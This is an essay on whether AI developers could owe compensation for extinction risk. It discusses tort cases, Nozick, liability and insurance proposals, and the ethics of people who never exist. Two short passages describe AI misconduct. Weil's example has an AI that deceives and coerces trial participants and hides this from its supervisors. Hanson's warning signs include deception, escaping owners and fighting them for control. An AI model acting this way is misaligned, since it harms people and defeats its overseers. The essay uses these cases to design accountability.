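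A recent climate case may cause a claimant more trouble. According to ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), 22 young people challenged three of President Trump's executive orders, arguing that the orders would increase fossil fuel pollution and violate their rights to life and liberty. The Ninth Circuit (2026) ruled against them in June, in another nonprecedential decision. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) reports that the judges found the injuries too speculative to trace to the orders and the relief beyond a court's power to give. The claimants could not connect their own danger to the orders, even though scientists understand climate change far better than the risk from AI. If several companies were developing AI, any one of them could argue that the girl would have faced much the same danger without it.

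### Negligence without harm

Adar and Perry would abolish the requirement of harm because, they argue, it contradicts the rest of negligence law. People must keep the foreseeable risks they impose on others reasonable, and on the usual view they owe this duty to particular people, who have a corresponding right. A careless person breaches the duty when they act, before anyone knows whether the act will hurt someone. Adar and Perry argue that if the breach violates a right, the person who holds that right should have a remedy at once. Instead, the law treats the act as a wrong only if an injury follows.

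They also think the rule is unfair, because a person in danger can only hope, and inefficient, because making people pay after an injury is an indirect way to make them careful beforehand. Their proposed remedies include injunctions, token sums, punitive damages, handing over profits, and damages based on the size of the risk. The girl could then sue during the danger or after it.

Adar and Perry report that courts have not accepted the general theory that an increased risk is a harm in itself. They also reject the theory, calling it "highly dubious" because exposure alone doesn't make anyone's condition worse. They object, too, that it merges the requirements of breach and harm. If creating an unreasonable risk counted as both, every careless act would satisfy the harm requirement, which would then exclude nobody. This is the main reason for calling the theory incoherent, and Adar and Perry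 avoid the problem by openly dropping the harm requirement.

Adar and Perry's own charge of incoherence is weaker than it looks. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 Scottish appeal to the House of Lords that shaped modern negligence law, Lord Macmillan said that the law takes no notice of "carelessness in the abstract". If the duty is only not to *injure* people through carelessness, as *Unrealized Torts* argues, the reckless driver breached no duty to the woman who got home safely. Adar and Perry reply that negligence law has never imposed an absolute duty to avoid harm. But a duty not to injure through carelessness isn't absolute, since a careful person who injures somebody doesn't breach it. Even under Adar and Perry's view of the duty, a legal system could reserve damages for people with losses.

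Their case for injunctions is stronger. They say that Buckley could not have obtained an order under existing negligence law to stop his exposure, even though his employer admitted negligence. The girl would have the same problem. A federal court might hear her case because the threat to her was credible, but then find that the developer had not yet committed a tort against her.

### Whether the courts' reasons apply to extinction

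If Buckley had later developed cancer, he could have sued for it. Turning healthy people away is easier to defend when they can sue later if they fall ill, but nobody could sue after extinction. That is a good reason to let people sue while the danger lasts. It is a weaker reason to compensate them afterwards, because by then they are not waiting for any injury to appear. Under the courts' rule, an asbestos company still has to pay its workers who fall ill, but an AI developer would never have to pay for the risk of extinction.

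Compensating people for a risk can also mean paying them twice. The man in the earlier example might collect £9,000 for the risk while he was healthy and then £300,000 for the disease. This can't happen with an award that covers only extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the second payment. If the award also covered lesser accidents, someone later injured by an AI system would already have received part of her damages.

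Judges also worry about how many claims an exception would let in. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann described a "sea of claimants" pressing to widen any exception to the ordinary rules. He gave the example of Mr Gregg, whose doctor wrongly told him that a cancerous lump was benign, which delayed his treatment and reduced his chances of survival. The House of Lords refused by a narrow majority to compensate him for the lost chance. Lord Hoffmann explained that there was no conceptual objection to compensating him, but that the change would have affected every medical negligence case, if not more.

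Extinction risk would affect everyone, so there would be about eight billion claimants. Their claims would be nearly identical and directed at a few companies, so a court could decide the main questions once. That would be more manageable than hearing claims from every pedestrian against every passing driver. The total compensation would be a bigger problem, since even $1,000 each would come to $8 trillion. A ruling for the claimants might also extend to governments with nuclear weapons and laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. Some people would welcome that, but a judge might prefer to leave the decision to a legislature.

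Speculative proof matters less for compensation than one might expect. Nobody in *Rothwell* needed to deny that asbestos was dangerous, and the Supreme Court accepted that the reckless driver put the woman at risk. The *Rothwell* claimants and the woman would have lost even with perfect evidence of the risk. Proof matters more for an injunction, which Wagner failed to get partly because his fears were speculative. It would also matter in dividing responsibility between companies. Lord Hoffmann suggested dividing it by how long each exposure to asbestos lasted, allowing for its intensity and the type of fibre, but AI has no comparable measure.

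Judge Gillmor's view that such disputes belong to politics makes most sense when everyone shares the danger, because the people at risk can vote for protection. That doesn't help the girl in Azerbaijan, who can't vote in American elections. An American judge could at most suggest that she ask her own government to complain to the US government.

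## When payment has to be made if extinction leaves no one to claim

Extinction would leave no claimant, court or solvent defendant. A developer that expects to pay only for damage it actually causes will therefore set aside nothing for extinction, whether it puts the chance at one in a million or one in four.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. These "practically non-compensable" harms include extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and disasters that would bankrupt the company and exceed any policy an insurer would write (he understands that policies top out at about $10 billion). In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told Filan that a company with a one-in-a-million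 chance of destroying the world and an even chance of making $100 billion would consider this a good bet, even though the world should not. The company's owners would die too, but their deaths would be a small part of the loss.

### Everyone exposed, or only the injured

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked what people without a government should do about actions that might violate someone's rights. He saw three options:

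1. Forbid the action and punish anyone who does it, even if it turns out to violate nobody's rights.
2. Allow it, provided that whoever does it compensates the people whose rights it actually violates.
3. Allow it, provided that whoever does it compensates everyone who runs the risk, hurt or not.

After a safe outcome, the girl in Azerbaijan gets money only under the third option. Nozick thought explicit payment for every risk would be fairer than letting people trade risks informally, but enormously cumbersome, because someone would have to measure each risk and transfer the money. The second option is much cheaper to run.

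For most risks, people can turn payment for bearing a risk into payment for harm, or the reverse. The people under Endörfer's flight paths, for example, could put their 50 cents each into a pool that pays the few whom falling debris injures. Or suppose an airline must pay $5 million to the estate of anyone it kills, and each person's chance of being killed is one in a million. A man can sell his right to that payment now, for up to $5, to a company that buys many such rights and collects if the airline kills him. He can then spend the money while he is alive.

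Neither conversion works for extinction. A pool would have nobody to pay, and no company would buy the right to a payment due after everyone's death. Under the second option, exposed people therefore get nothing before or after the outcome.

A developer can't treat the second option as permission either. Nozick notes that if some injuries are beyond compensation, a rule allowing them "provided compensation is paid" in effect forbids them, because nobody could meet the condition. Nobody could keep a promise to compensate everyone after killing them. That leaves prohibition or payment to everyone exposed to the risk, and for risks of death in general he suggests that payment might be the next best thing.

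Nozick found the third option plausible only if imposing a risk itself violates rights, perhaps because people know about the risk and fear it. The girl doesn't fear the risk, so her claim would need another basis, such as McCarthy's view that every risk infringes a right. Nozick also discusses a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to impose normal risks of death on one another because each gains the freedom to do the same. Drivers can make this trade, but the girl can't because she does nothing that endangers the developer.

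### Paying before the outcome

A proposal its supporters call "apocalypse insurance" applies the third option to AI. It rests on a libertarian objection to people who keep the winnings from a gamble and leave others with the losses. Ordinary insurance can solve this problem when the losses are small enough. If each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times its own wealth, each can put a tenth of its wealth into a pool, which would cover the one firm expected to cause damage.

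An insurer would sell a policy against extinction for very little, because it would never have to pay out. Under the proposal, the developer would therefore immediately pay each person it endangers, as the price of being allowed to take the risk. The price would rise with the danger, so a reckless company could not afford to continue. A company might pay part of the price with a share of what its AI later earns. Supporters use the proposal to show how far AI companies are from paying for the risks they impose, and don't expect governments to set it up.

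A developer that couldn't pay would have to stop. Nozick was uneasy about banning risky activities just because the people doing them couldn't cover the risks. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban would seriously disadvantage him, so the people it makes safer may owe him compensation. But Nozick denied that people living near a factory must compensate its owner for preventing him from using a very risky process that is harmless "if things go well". An AI developer resembles the factory owner much more than the driver.

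### Paying after a near miss

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes charging a developer for the risk of a catastrophe when one of its systems causes a smaller accident. In one example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages (money awarded beyond the claimant's loss) on top of the $100,000.

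The jury would be better able to estimate the risk than a regulator was before release, because it would have seen how the system failed. But it must not rely too much on hindsight. As Weil told Filan, the chance of a worse disaster is in a sense zero once the accident is over, so the jury has to ask how likely the company should have thought such a disaster was when it released the system.

One hundred people would collect the damages for a risk to everybody, and the girl, who was also endangered, would get nothing. This isn't a fault from Weil's point of view, since he cares more that developers expect to pay than about who receives the money. However, developers would expect to pay only if smaller accidents were likely. If a dangerous system had only a one in four chance of causing a smaller accident before a catastrophe, courts would have to charge $8 billion after that accident for the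 developer to expect to pay $2 billion. If the system hid its flaws until it could do the most damage, courts could charge nothing. Weil concedes that his plan works badly if warnings are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are.

American law is also an obstacle, because courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages and are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He would also require developers to buy insurance, with coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't persuade an insurer or its investors to cover a system couldn't release it. Developers would then start paying early, but to an insurer.

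The economist Robin Hanson had published a related plan on his blog, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson expects many near misses for every complete disaster, such as a system that tries to escape its owners and fails. He would hold owners liable for these however careful they had been, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and would require them to insure. The damages would follow a formula:

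D = (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* and *F* are numbers that policymakers choose, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owners, and fighting the owners for control. Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 4, and three of the signs contributed to the clinical trial's $10 million of harm. The owner would owe $11 million × 4³, or $704 million. With a fourth sign, it would owe $2.8 billion.

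The formula limits how much judges and juries can improvise, as Hanson intended. Weil objects that it weights the signs equally for no clear reason, that many of the signs are matters of degree, and that it is only loosely related to the size of the unrealized risk. A commentator in another post, *Foom Liability*, first thought Hanson's plan was close to a ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a pause. He would require the most ambitious companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

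In June 2024 Hanson added that the victims should receive only part of the money, with the rest going to "a much more diffuse recipient", whom he doesn't identify. If that recipient were the whole exposed population, his plan would pay the girl a little after each near miss, and Weil's $2 billion could go to the same people. Neither proposal would pay her if the danger passed without an accident.

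### Paying the state

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages would make developers careful, because courts would estimate the risks inconsistently and a company might decide its money was better spent on good lawyers than on safety. Trout proposes that the government insure developers against the largest disasters and charge them a compulsory fee for every training run above a certain size.

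The fee would depend on the risk. The United States charged nuclear plants a similar fee, but calculated it by multiplying each plant's maximum output by a fixed rate, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more safely. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including the developers, on how likely particular disasters are. Each expert would also predict what the others would answer. Under this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, experts would earn the most for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. If experts expect nearly everyone else to be honest, they would earn the most by answering honestly. Developers would still want to report low risks, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee.

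Although the scheme takes the form of insurance, it can't insure anyone against extinction. Trout notes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. For extinction, the fee is a tax on risk, as he accepts. It has the advantage of being due before any accident happens.

The money would go back into safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many backers. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching, a project that receives $4 million from one company gets no government money, but one that receives $1 million from each of four companies gets another $12 million. The girl would receive no cash. She might still prefer this arrangement while the danger lasts, because research that makes her less likely to die could be worth more to her than her share of the fees, but that reason disappears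 once the danger is over.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make payment after a disaster more reliable. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, warned that abandoning liability could leave a "regulatory vacuum". Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposed that if one company causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other leading AI companies should cover the rest in proportion to how risky each of them is. The idea comes from the funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. It would help the victims of a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and would give companies a reason to watch one another. It would not work after extinction, because there would be no other companies left to pay.

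Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that work on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected compensation, especially for people injured by systems built in another country. Tran looks to vaccine injury funds and nuclear liability treaties for models but does not propose a particular scheme. A fund of this kind could pay an injured Azerbaijani without requiring her to sue in an American court, which most proposals don't offer, but she could claim only if she had been injured.

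Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability, which makes companies liable regardless of fault, could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because liability and insurance depend on each other. This matters for Weil and Hanson, who want both strict liability and compulsory insurance.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | Who receives the money | Does it pay people for exposure alone? |
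|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalypse insurance | The developer | Before the outcome | Everyone exposed | Yes |
| Weil | The developer or its insurer | After a smaller accident | The people it injured | No |
| Hanson | The developer or its insurer | After a near miss | The people it injured, and a wider group he doesn't define | Possibly |
| Trout | The developer | At each training run | The state, to fund safety research | No |
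| Friedman | Other developers, if the responsible one can't | After a catastrophe with survivors | The people it injured | No |

### A price for the risk

Suppose a developer paid nobody in advance and humanity survived. The survivors have suffered no loss from extinction, so they have a stronger claim to payment for the risk than to damages, just as the neighbour could ask for the hire of his car. A commercial diver keeps his danger money when he surfaces unhurt, because he earned it by making the dive. Nozick makes the same point about dangerous jobs, whose higher wages compensate workers whether or not an accident happens. On this view, the developer owes the girl money for bearing the risk, even though she survived.

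The developer owes the price of the risk whether or not extinction happens. If it waits to pay, it can deliver the money only if humanity survives, so people would be compensated only for a disaster that didn't happen. If it pays in advance, people receive the money either way, though it would buy them little if extinction came soon.

Compensation should be larger if it is paid only after the risk has passed. Suppose the girl would have accepted $900 immediately for a 10% risk of extinction. If she is paid only after a safe outcome, she has a 90% chance of receiving the money, so she would need to be promised $1,000 for the offer to be worth as much, ignoring interest. In general, if the risk is *p*, the later payment is the earlier one divided by 1 − *p*. The larger payment costs the developer no more on average, since there is a 10% chance it never has to pay.

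Such a debt can affect the developer's choices in a way damages for extinction can't, because it falls due if humanity survives, which is the outcome the developer hopes for. It would also reward care, provided the amount depends on the risk indicated by the evidence at the time. A company that spent another six months on testing and halved the risk would owe less.

Nozick distinguishes full compensation from market compensation. Full compensation is just enough to make someone say afterwards that she is glad the thing happened. For a girl who never heard of the danger and is perfectly well, that could be nothing. Market compensation is what she would have got by negotiating beforehand, and it is usually more. Survivors who ask for a price are asking for market compensation. Nozick admits that nobody can be sure how much that is without actually holding the negotiations, particularly where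 people are afraid, because people see their fear differently in hindsight.

On this view, the man who died of a stroke halfway through the danger period also has a better claim. A diver who is run over on his way home has still earned his danger money, and his widow can collect it. Similarly, the man's heirs could claim payment for the danger he lived through.

### Objections to the price

Some people rightly object that a payment in advance isn't insurance, because insurance pays only people who suffer a loss and an advance payment goes to everyone. The difference matters mainly because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, which gives it a reason to investigate. Nobody has that reason with extinction, so someone else has to estimate the risk. Trout's survey could do so without relying on the developer's word. The government could then collect the fees he proposes and pay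 some of them to the public.

The second objection is that a promise to pay from future profits costs the developer almost nothing today, so it would be nearly useless as a deterrent. Suppose a company expects to end up owning 10% of the world's wealth. It could promise to keep 9% and give 1% to everyone else, which might be far more than people would have asked for. It would still take the same risk, because it would give up little compared with what it hopes to gain.

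One can reply that a price may be fair without deterring anybody. A rich man who pays his diver well may send him down every day. But the promise has other weaknesses. If a slower and safer company would have produced the same wealth a few years later, the developer would be paying people with money they might have had anyway. And a developer that had built superintelligence might be too powerful for any court to hold to its promise. The best answer is probably to make the developer pay part of the price in cash before training starts and give independent trustees shares to cover the rest. The developer would bear the expense of the cash payment immediately, and the trustees could pay out after a safe outcome without the developer's cooperation.

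The most serious objection is that nobody asked the girl whether she would accept the risk, so the payment is a forced sale at a price the other side set. Hayenhjelm thinks that an offer made in advance can be good enough to tempt someone to accept a risk, but that the payment doesn't justify the risk if the person never accepts.

Nozick was willing to let people act without consent in some cases, if they paid afterwards and asking beforehand was impossible or extremely expensive. Asking eight billion people would certainly be expensive, and a single refusal would stop the project. But he excluded acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be fully compensated. In his example, a man who hears that his neighbour got $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbour lucky. If a stranger then tells him "I may break your arm in the next month" and promises $2,000 if he does, the man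 will spend the month afraid. Most people who understood the risk of extinction would surely fear it more than a broken arm, and no one could even guarantee them compensation.

A developer that takes the risk without permission can still owe the price, but paying it does not give the developer permission to take the risk. Similarly, a hotel guest who stays after the manager tells him to leave still owes for the extra nights, but paying for them doesn't entitle him to stay.

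Hayenhjelm gives survivors some support. She separates the wrong of exposing people to a new or greater risk from the wrong of injuring some of them, and thinks a wrongdoer can make up for the first afterwards even if no one is injured. But paying a price doesn't express the regret she requires, so a company that paid it would still owe an apology. She also sees a use for money where everyone has agreed to a risky activity but some bear more of the danger, such as people who live next to a nuclear power station. With extinction the danger is the same for everyone, though the profits are likely to be unequal.

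## Whether people who never exist could have a complaint

Any compensation for the risk is owed to people who were alive to bear it. But their deaths may not be the largest loss in an extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought going from 99% to 100% was much worse than going from peace to 99%, because killing the last 1% would also prevent every later generation from existing.

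If that loss belongs to the people who would have been born, their complaint is far larger than those of everyone now alive, including the girl in Azerbaijan. A 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If the reachable universe could support 10<sup>35</sup> lives, as Bostrom and colleagues guess, it also amounts to an expected loss of 10<sup>34</sup> future lives.

### A pill that ends humanity

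Writers on extinction distinguish going extinct, the process, from being extinct, the condition that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. Some think the process accounts for everything bad about extinction. On their view, killing everyone would be terrible for the same reasons that killing one person is, and the empty world afterwards would not make it worse. Others think the empty world is a further loss. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains why many people are drawn to this view. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Their deaths seem to differ from an extinction because other people will outlive them.

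An extinction caused by AI would both kill people and prevent later people from existing, so it is a poor case for finding out which of these matters. Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that separates these effects by giving everyone who takes it the best possible life but leaving them infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, assigns values to the outcomes. If many people refuse the pill, everyone now alive has a life worth 8, and a great many later people have lives worth 10. If everyone takes it, those now alive have lives worth 10, and nobody comes after them. The pill makes nobody who ever exists worse off, so anyone who thinks it wrong to take it must appeal to the people who would have followed, or to something that isn't a loss to any person.

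### Looking for someone to complain

*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, by Kaczmarek and Beard, describes the view that makes the pill permissible. On certain plausible moral theories, it would not be wrong for humanity to end itself by unanimous decision, because the act would wrong nobody. The principle behind this is what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, that an act is wrong only if it has wronged somebody who exists or will exist.

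The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar view from Scanlon's contractualism, on which people can reject a principle only because of what it means for them personally. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilization.
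3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause them psychological trauma.

She accepts only the last two. She rejects the loss of civilization because it doesn't have to burden anyone in particular, and the loss of future lives because nobody bears it. If people follow a principle that allows them not to create someone, that person never exists to be burdened by it. Following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, she adds that a person must exist before having any interests, and that existence isn't itself one of those interests.

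On this account, a developer whose AI killed everyone would have wronged the eight billion people it killed and nobody else. The pill would be permissible if everyone took it freely and the prospect of being the last generation didn't distress them. Many people will find that hard to accept, and the philosopher Johann Frick tries to explain why without claiming that people who never exist have a complaint.

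In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only because it is useful or pleasant for someone. He thinks humanity is special partly because of its capacities for reason and language, its art and science, and its sense of history. He thinks the right response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future. This doesn't require as many people as possible, since one can cherish something without wanting more of it.

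In a later paper, *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns asks what exactly has this value. She contrasts humanity with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can preserve without building another. Human beings die, so humanity is more like a forest, which disappears unless someone keeps planting trees. If "humanity" means all human beings taken together, someone could respect its value, want no more of it, and let it die out. Frick told her he doesn't intend that conclusion. If "humanity" means something over and above the people, Frick has to explain how it could continue without new people. Her forest comparison suggests an answer, that a forester has to replace the trees that die but needn't plant as many as the land will hold.

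*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) objects that giving humanity a value of its own, in addition to the welfare of future lives, inevitably creates conflicts. Roberts raises a related worry that anyone who ranks extinction as the worst possible outcome may have to prefer humanity's survival even where it makes life much worse for people who would exist either way.

If Frick is right, a developer that wiped out humanity would have destroyed something precious in addition to killing everyone. But the developer could not owe money to the value of humanity, because that value is not a person, and if humanity survives, none of it has been lost.

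Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction would wrong past generations, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. On their view, someone who makes a sacrifice for others entrusts those people with making the most of it. If this is right, taking the pill would be wrong even under the No Complainants Claim, since past generations did exist.

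Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. Suppose a soldier died in 1944 to free his country, and its people lived in freedom for a century before taking the pill. One could say they realized the benefits of his death many times over, or that they threw away all the benefits still to come. Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that being brought into existence benefits people. If it doesn't, the soldier's sacrifice is worth no less when there are no more people to enjoy the freedom he won.

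Even if Kaczmarek and Beard are right, the soldier's heirs could claim little compensation. The heirs of a man who dies halfway through the danger period can claim for the danger he lived through, but the soldier was never exposed to AI. If humanity survives, people will also continue to enjoy what he died for. At most, his heirs could ask the developer to acknowledge that it put what he died for at risk.

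### Whether existence can be a benefit

For much of his life, Parfit thought that the reasons for creating future people could not come from those people. In a paper published after his death, he argued that coming into existence can be *good for* a person even though it isn't *better for* her than never existing. The girl in Azerbaijan might have a granddaughter in 2080 who enjoys her life. That life is good for the granddaughter, but not better for her than never existing, because then she wouldn't be there to be worse off. Parfit thought that its being good for her was enough to give us a reason to create her. Under what he called the Wide Person-Affecting Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have. The pill's outcome is worse in this way because it prevents a great many lives worth 10 and gives each person alive a gain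 of only 2.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, use Parfit's idea against Finneron-Burns. They argue that she counts only people's interest in avoiding burdens and overlooks their interest in receiving benefits. If the granddaughter exists, she is glad to be alive and has a reason to reject any principle that would have prevented her birth. Beard and Kaczmarek think that people who choose the outcome in which she is never born ignore that reason, and that this can wrong her.

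Beard and Kaczmarek's best evidence is the case of a child whose life would contain nothing but agony. Almost everyone thinks it wrong to create such a child because of what the life would be like for her. If a bad life can count against creating someone, it seems arbitrary to deny that a good life can count in favour. Finneron-Burns could answer that the suffering child exists and can complain, whereas the happy child who is never born can't. Beard and Kaczmarek think this begs the question by assuming that only people who bear a burden have standing.

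They also discuss an argument from Kumar, who asks why it should matter that people who never exist are not harmed, if a drunk driver wrongs people he doesn't hit. The argument resembles the one for the girl in Azerbaijan, who was exposed to danger but not harmed, except that she was alive and the developer could put her life at risk. Finneron-Burns replies that the people whose interests one fails to consider may be hypothetical, but they must occupy a position that an actual person could occupy, and never having existed isn't such a position.

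### The couple who stop at two

Suppose a couple with two children decide not to have a third, who would have been happy. If people who never exist can complain of not being created, this couple has wronged somebody. Almost anything people do also affects who meets whom and when they conceive a child, so nearly every choice keeps some possible people from existing. Finneron-Burns points out that even everyday activities would then be wrong.

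The objection is strongest against the view that never existing is as bad for someone as having a life that is neither good nor bad. On that view, not having the third child harms her as much as removing all the value from a living child's life. Beard and Kaczmarek, who reject this view, answer that an existing person's claim to be made better off differs in kind from a possible person's claim to exist, and can take priority over it. The couple could then put their own wishes first, and a government could put its citizens first.

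Roberts criticizes views on which the weaker losses of people who never exist can, in large enough numbers, outweigh a loss to someone who exists. She asks how many happy children it would take to make up for mistreating one child, whether twenty, thirty or forty. People who hold such views tend not to give a number. Beard and Kaczmarek could avoid this objection by giving existing people's claims absolute priority over those of any number of possible people.

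Ranking the claims explains why the couple may stop at two, but the third child still has a claim. McCarthy holds that someone who justifiably infringes a right still owes compensation, as the backpacker who broke into the cabin does. On that principle, the couple would owe something to the third child, and also to the fourth and fifth. A defender of claims to existence would have to say that such claims never create a debt when other claims override them, or never create one at all. Either reply makes them unlike the claims for which people pay compensation.

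The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, has admitted to a similar dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe. If it is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most of them would accept. Claims that rank low can still matter, though. A couple's wish not to have a third child is a strong reason because it concerns their bodies and the shape of their lives. A company's wish to release its system in March instead of September is a much weaker reason, and even a weak complaint might outweigh it.

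Frick supports the opposite view with another everyday example, from the philosopher John Broome. When governments decide whether to pay for a safer road, they count the people it will save but not the descendants those people will have, who will eventually outnumber them. This reflects what Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that planners ignore the descendants only because nobody can tell how their lives will go. When people do know, as in genetic research meant to spare future people from disabilities, they count the effects. But wanting the children who will be born to be healthy doesn't commit anyone to wanting more children, so this example doesn't refute the intuition.

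### A loss that doesn't count

Roberts's paper offers a way to take people who may never exist seriously without giving them a complaint. She agrees with McMahan that possible people matter for their own sake, whether or not they ever exist, and that a good life benefits the person who gets it. She goes further than he does by holding that never existing can be worse for someone. Her example is the third child she could have had but didn't, who she supposes would have been happy and made nobody else's life worse.

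On Roberts's view, the child did lose something, but the loss has no moral weight. Under her *loss distinction thesis*, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some point in that outcome. The third child never exists in the world where she misses out, so her loss doesn't make that world worse, and Roberts was free not to have her. A child born into misery does exist in the world where she suffers, so her loss counts fully. This gives Roberts a principled reason to treat the happy child and the miserable child differently. McMahan denies that anyone has such a reason.

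McMahan offers a counterexample to Roberts's view. Suppose people could populate a distant planet, knowing that a great many of its inhabitants would have good lives and a much smaller number would have terrible ones. If the happy lives count for nothing and the terrible ones count fully, settling the planet would be wrong, which seems absurd. Roberts replies by considering each possible inhabitant separately. Each has a high chance of a good life and a low chance of a bad one, and parents may take such a gamble for their own child when the alternative is a life of no value. She concludes that people may settle the planet.

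However, Roberts still ranks the settled planet below the empty one if some of its inhabitants are miserable. This is a serious drawback, since any long human future will contain some people whose lives are terrible. She also doesn't claim to have proved her thesis. She argues only that McMahan's explanation of why extinction is so bad depends on the thesis being false, and that he can't simply assume this. Her view is at least as plausible as Beard and Kaczmarek's, and it better explains why nobody apologizes to the children they decided not to have.

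### How strong the complaint would be

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that any claims future people have against extinction are extremely weak. Her target is longtermism, the view that people often ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of those living in the very far future. She grants that future people can complain about their welfare just as present people can. She also assumes that the number of future people is fixed, which leaves out people who would never exist, whose claims are weaker than those of the people she considers.

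In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove that risk. A man named Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. Doctors can afford either the pill for everyone or the treatment for Arthur. The pill would save 5,000 people on average, but each person who didn't get it could complain only about a tiny risk, while Arthur faces near-certain death. If people may not add up their complaints, the doctors should treat Arthur.

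Someone could answer on behalf of the 5,000 who will actually die. That answer works where somebody is nearly certain to be hurt, as under Endörfer's flight paths. But if the risk of the disease were shared, like the risk from AI, there would be 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.995%, and Arthur would win again. Curran reaches the same conclusion in *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025).

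The argument seems to prove too much. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city's ten million inhabitants, and a government must choose between protecting them and treating one dying man. Most people think it should protect the city. Curran agrees that contractualism would be in trouble if it couldn't allow this. She replies that governments can justify a whole programme of protection against natural disasters, because some disaster will probably strike eventually and the programme can be expected to save lives. She doubts that this justification extends to measures against catastrophic risks.

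Her conclusion applies less to a reckless developer than it seems to, because she asks whether people must spend money to reduce a danger, while a developer creates one. The complaints in her examples are also weak because the probabilities are tiny, whereas anyone facing a 10% chance of death has a strong complaint.

Complaints from people who might never exist have a similar weakness, for a different reason. Suppose that one particular possible person has a one in a billion chance of being born if humanity survives. This is probably far too high, given how many meetings and conceptions would have to go right. A 10% risk of extinction then lowers her chance of existing by one in ten billion, so judged by her own prospects, she has almost nothing to complain about. Complaining on behalf of whoever would have been born doesn't solve the problem. Somebody certainly would have been born, but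 who it would have been depends on what happens, so there is no particular person to whom a developer could owe money.

### Why nobody can collect for the unborn

People who never exist have no claim to compensation, regardless of whether Finneron-Burns or Parfit is right about existence. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to be paid, and unlike the dead, people who were never born could not have been paid beforehand either. If humanity survives, extinction has prevented no births, so the loss that might have been compensated never occurred.

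A developer could try to compensate in advance people who might never exist by putting money in trust for them, as a grandfather sometimes does for grandchildren he doesn't have yet. The grandchildren receive the money only if they are born. Similarly, a trust set up during the danger period would pay no one if humanity went extinct. If humanity survived, it would pay people born later, though whether they are owed anything is a separate question.

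Survivors also cannot collect on behalf of people who never exist. An executor can claim what a dead person was owed, but someone who never existed was never owed anything that could pass to an heir. A survivor who sued on behalf of generations lost to extinction would be suing over an extinction that had not happened, since she would be alive to sue. She would keep any money she won, even though the loss was not hers.

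The closest thing to an exception is a couple who decided against having children because they expected the world to end. Even on Parfit's view, the developer has no way to compensate the child the couple would have had. The couple may have a claim because they lost the family they wanted, but any payment would be for their loss, not the child's.

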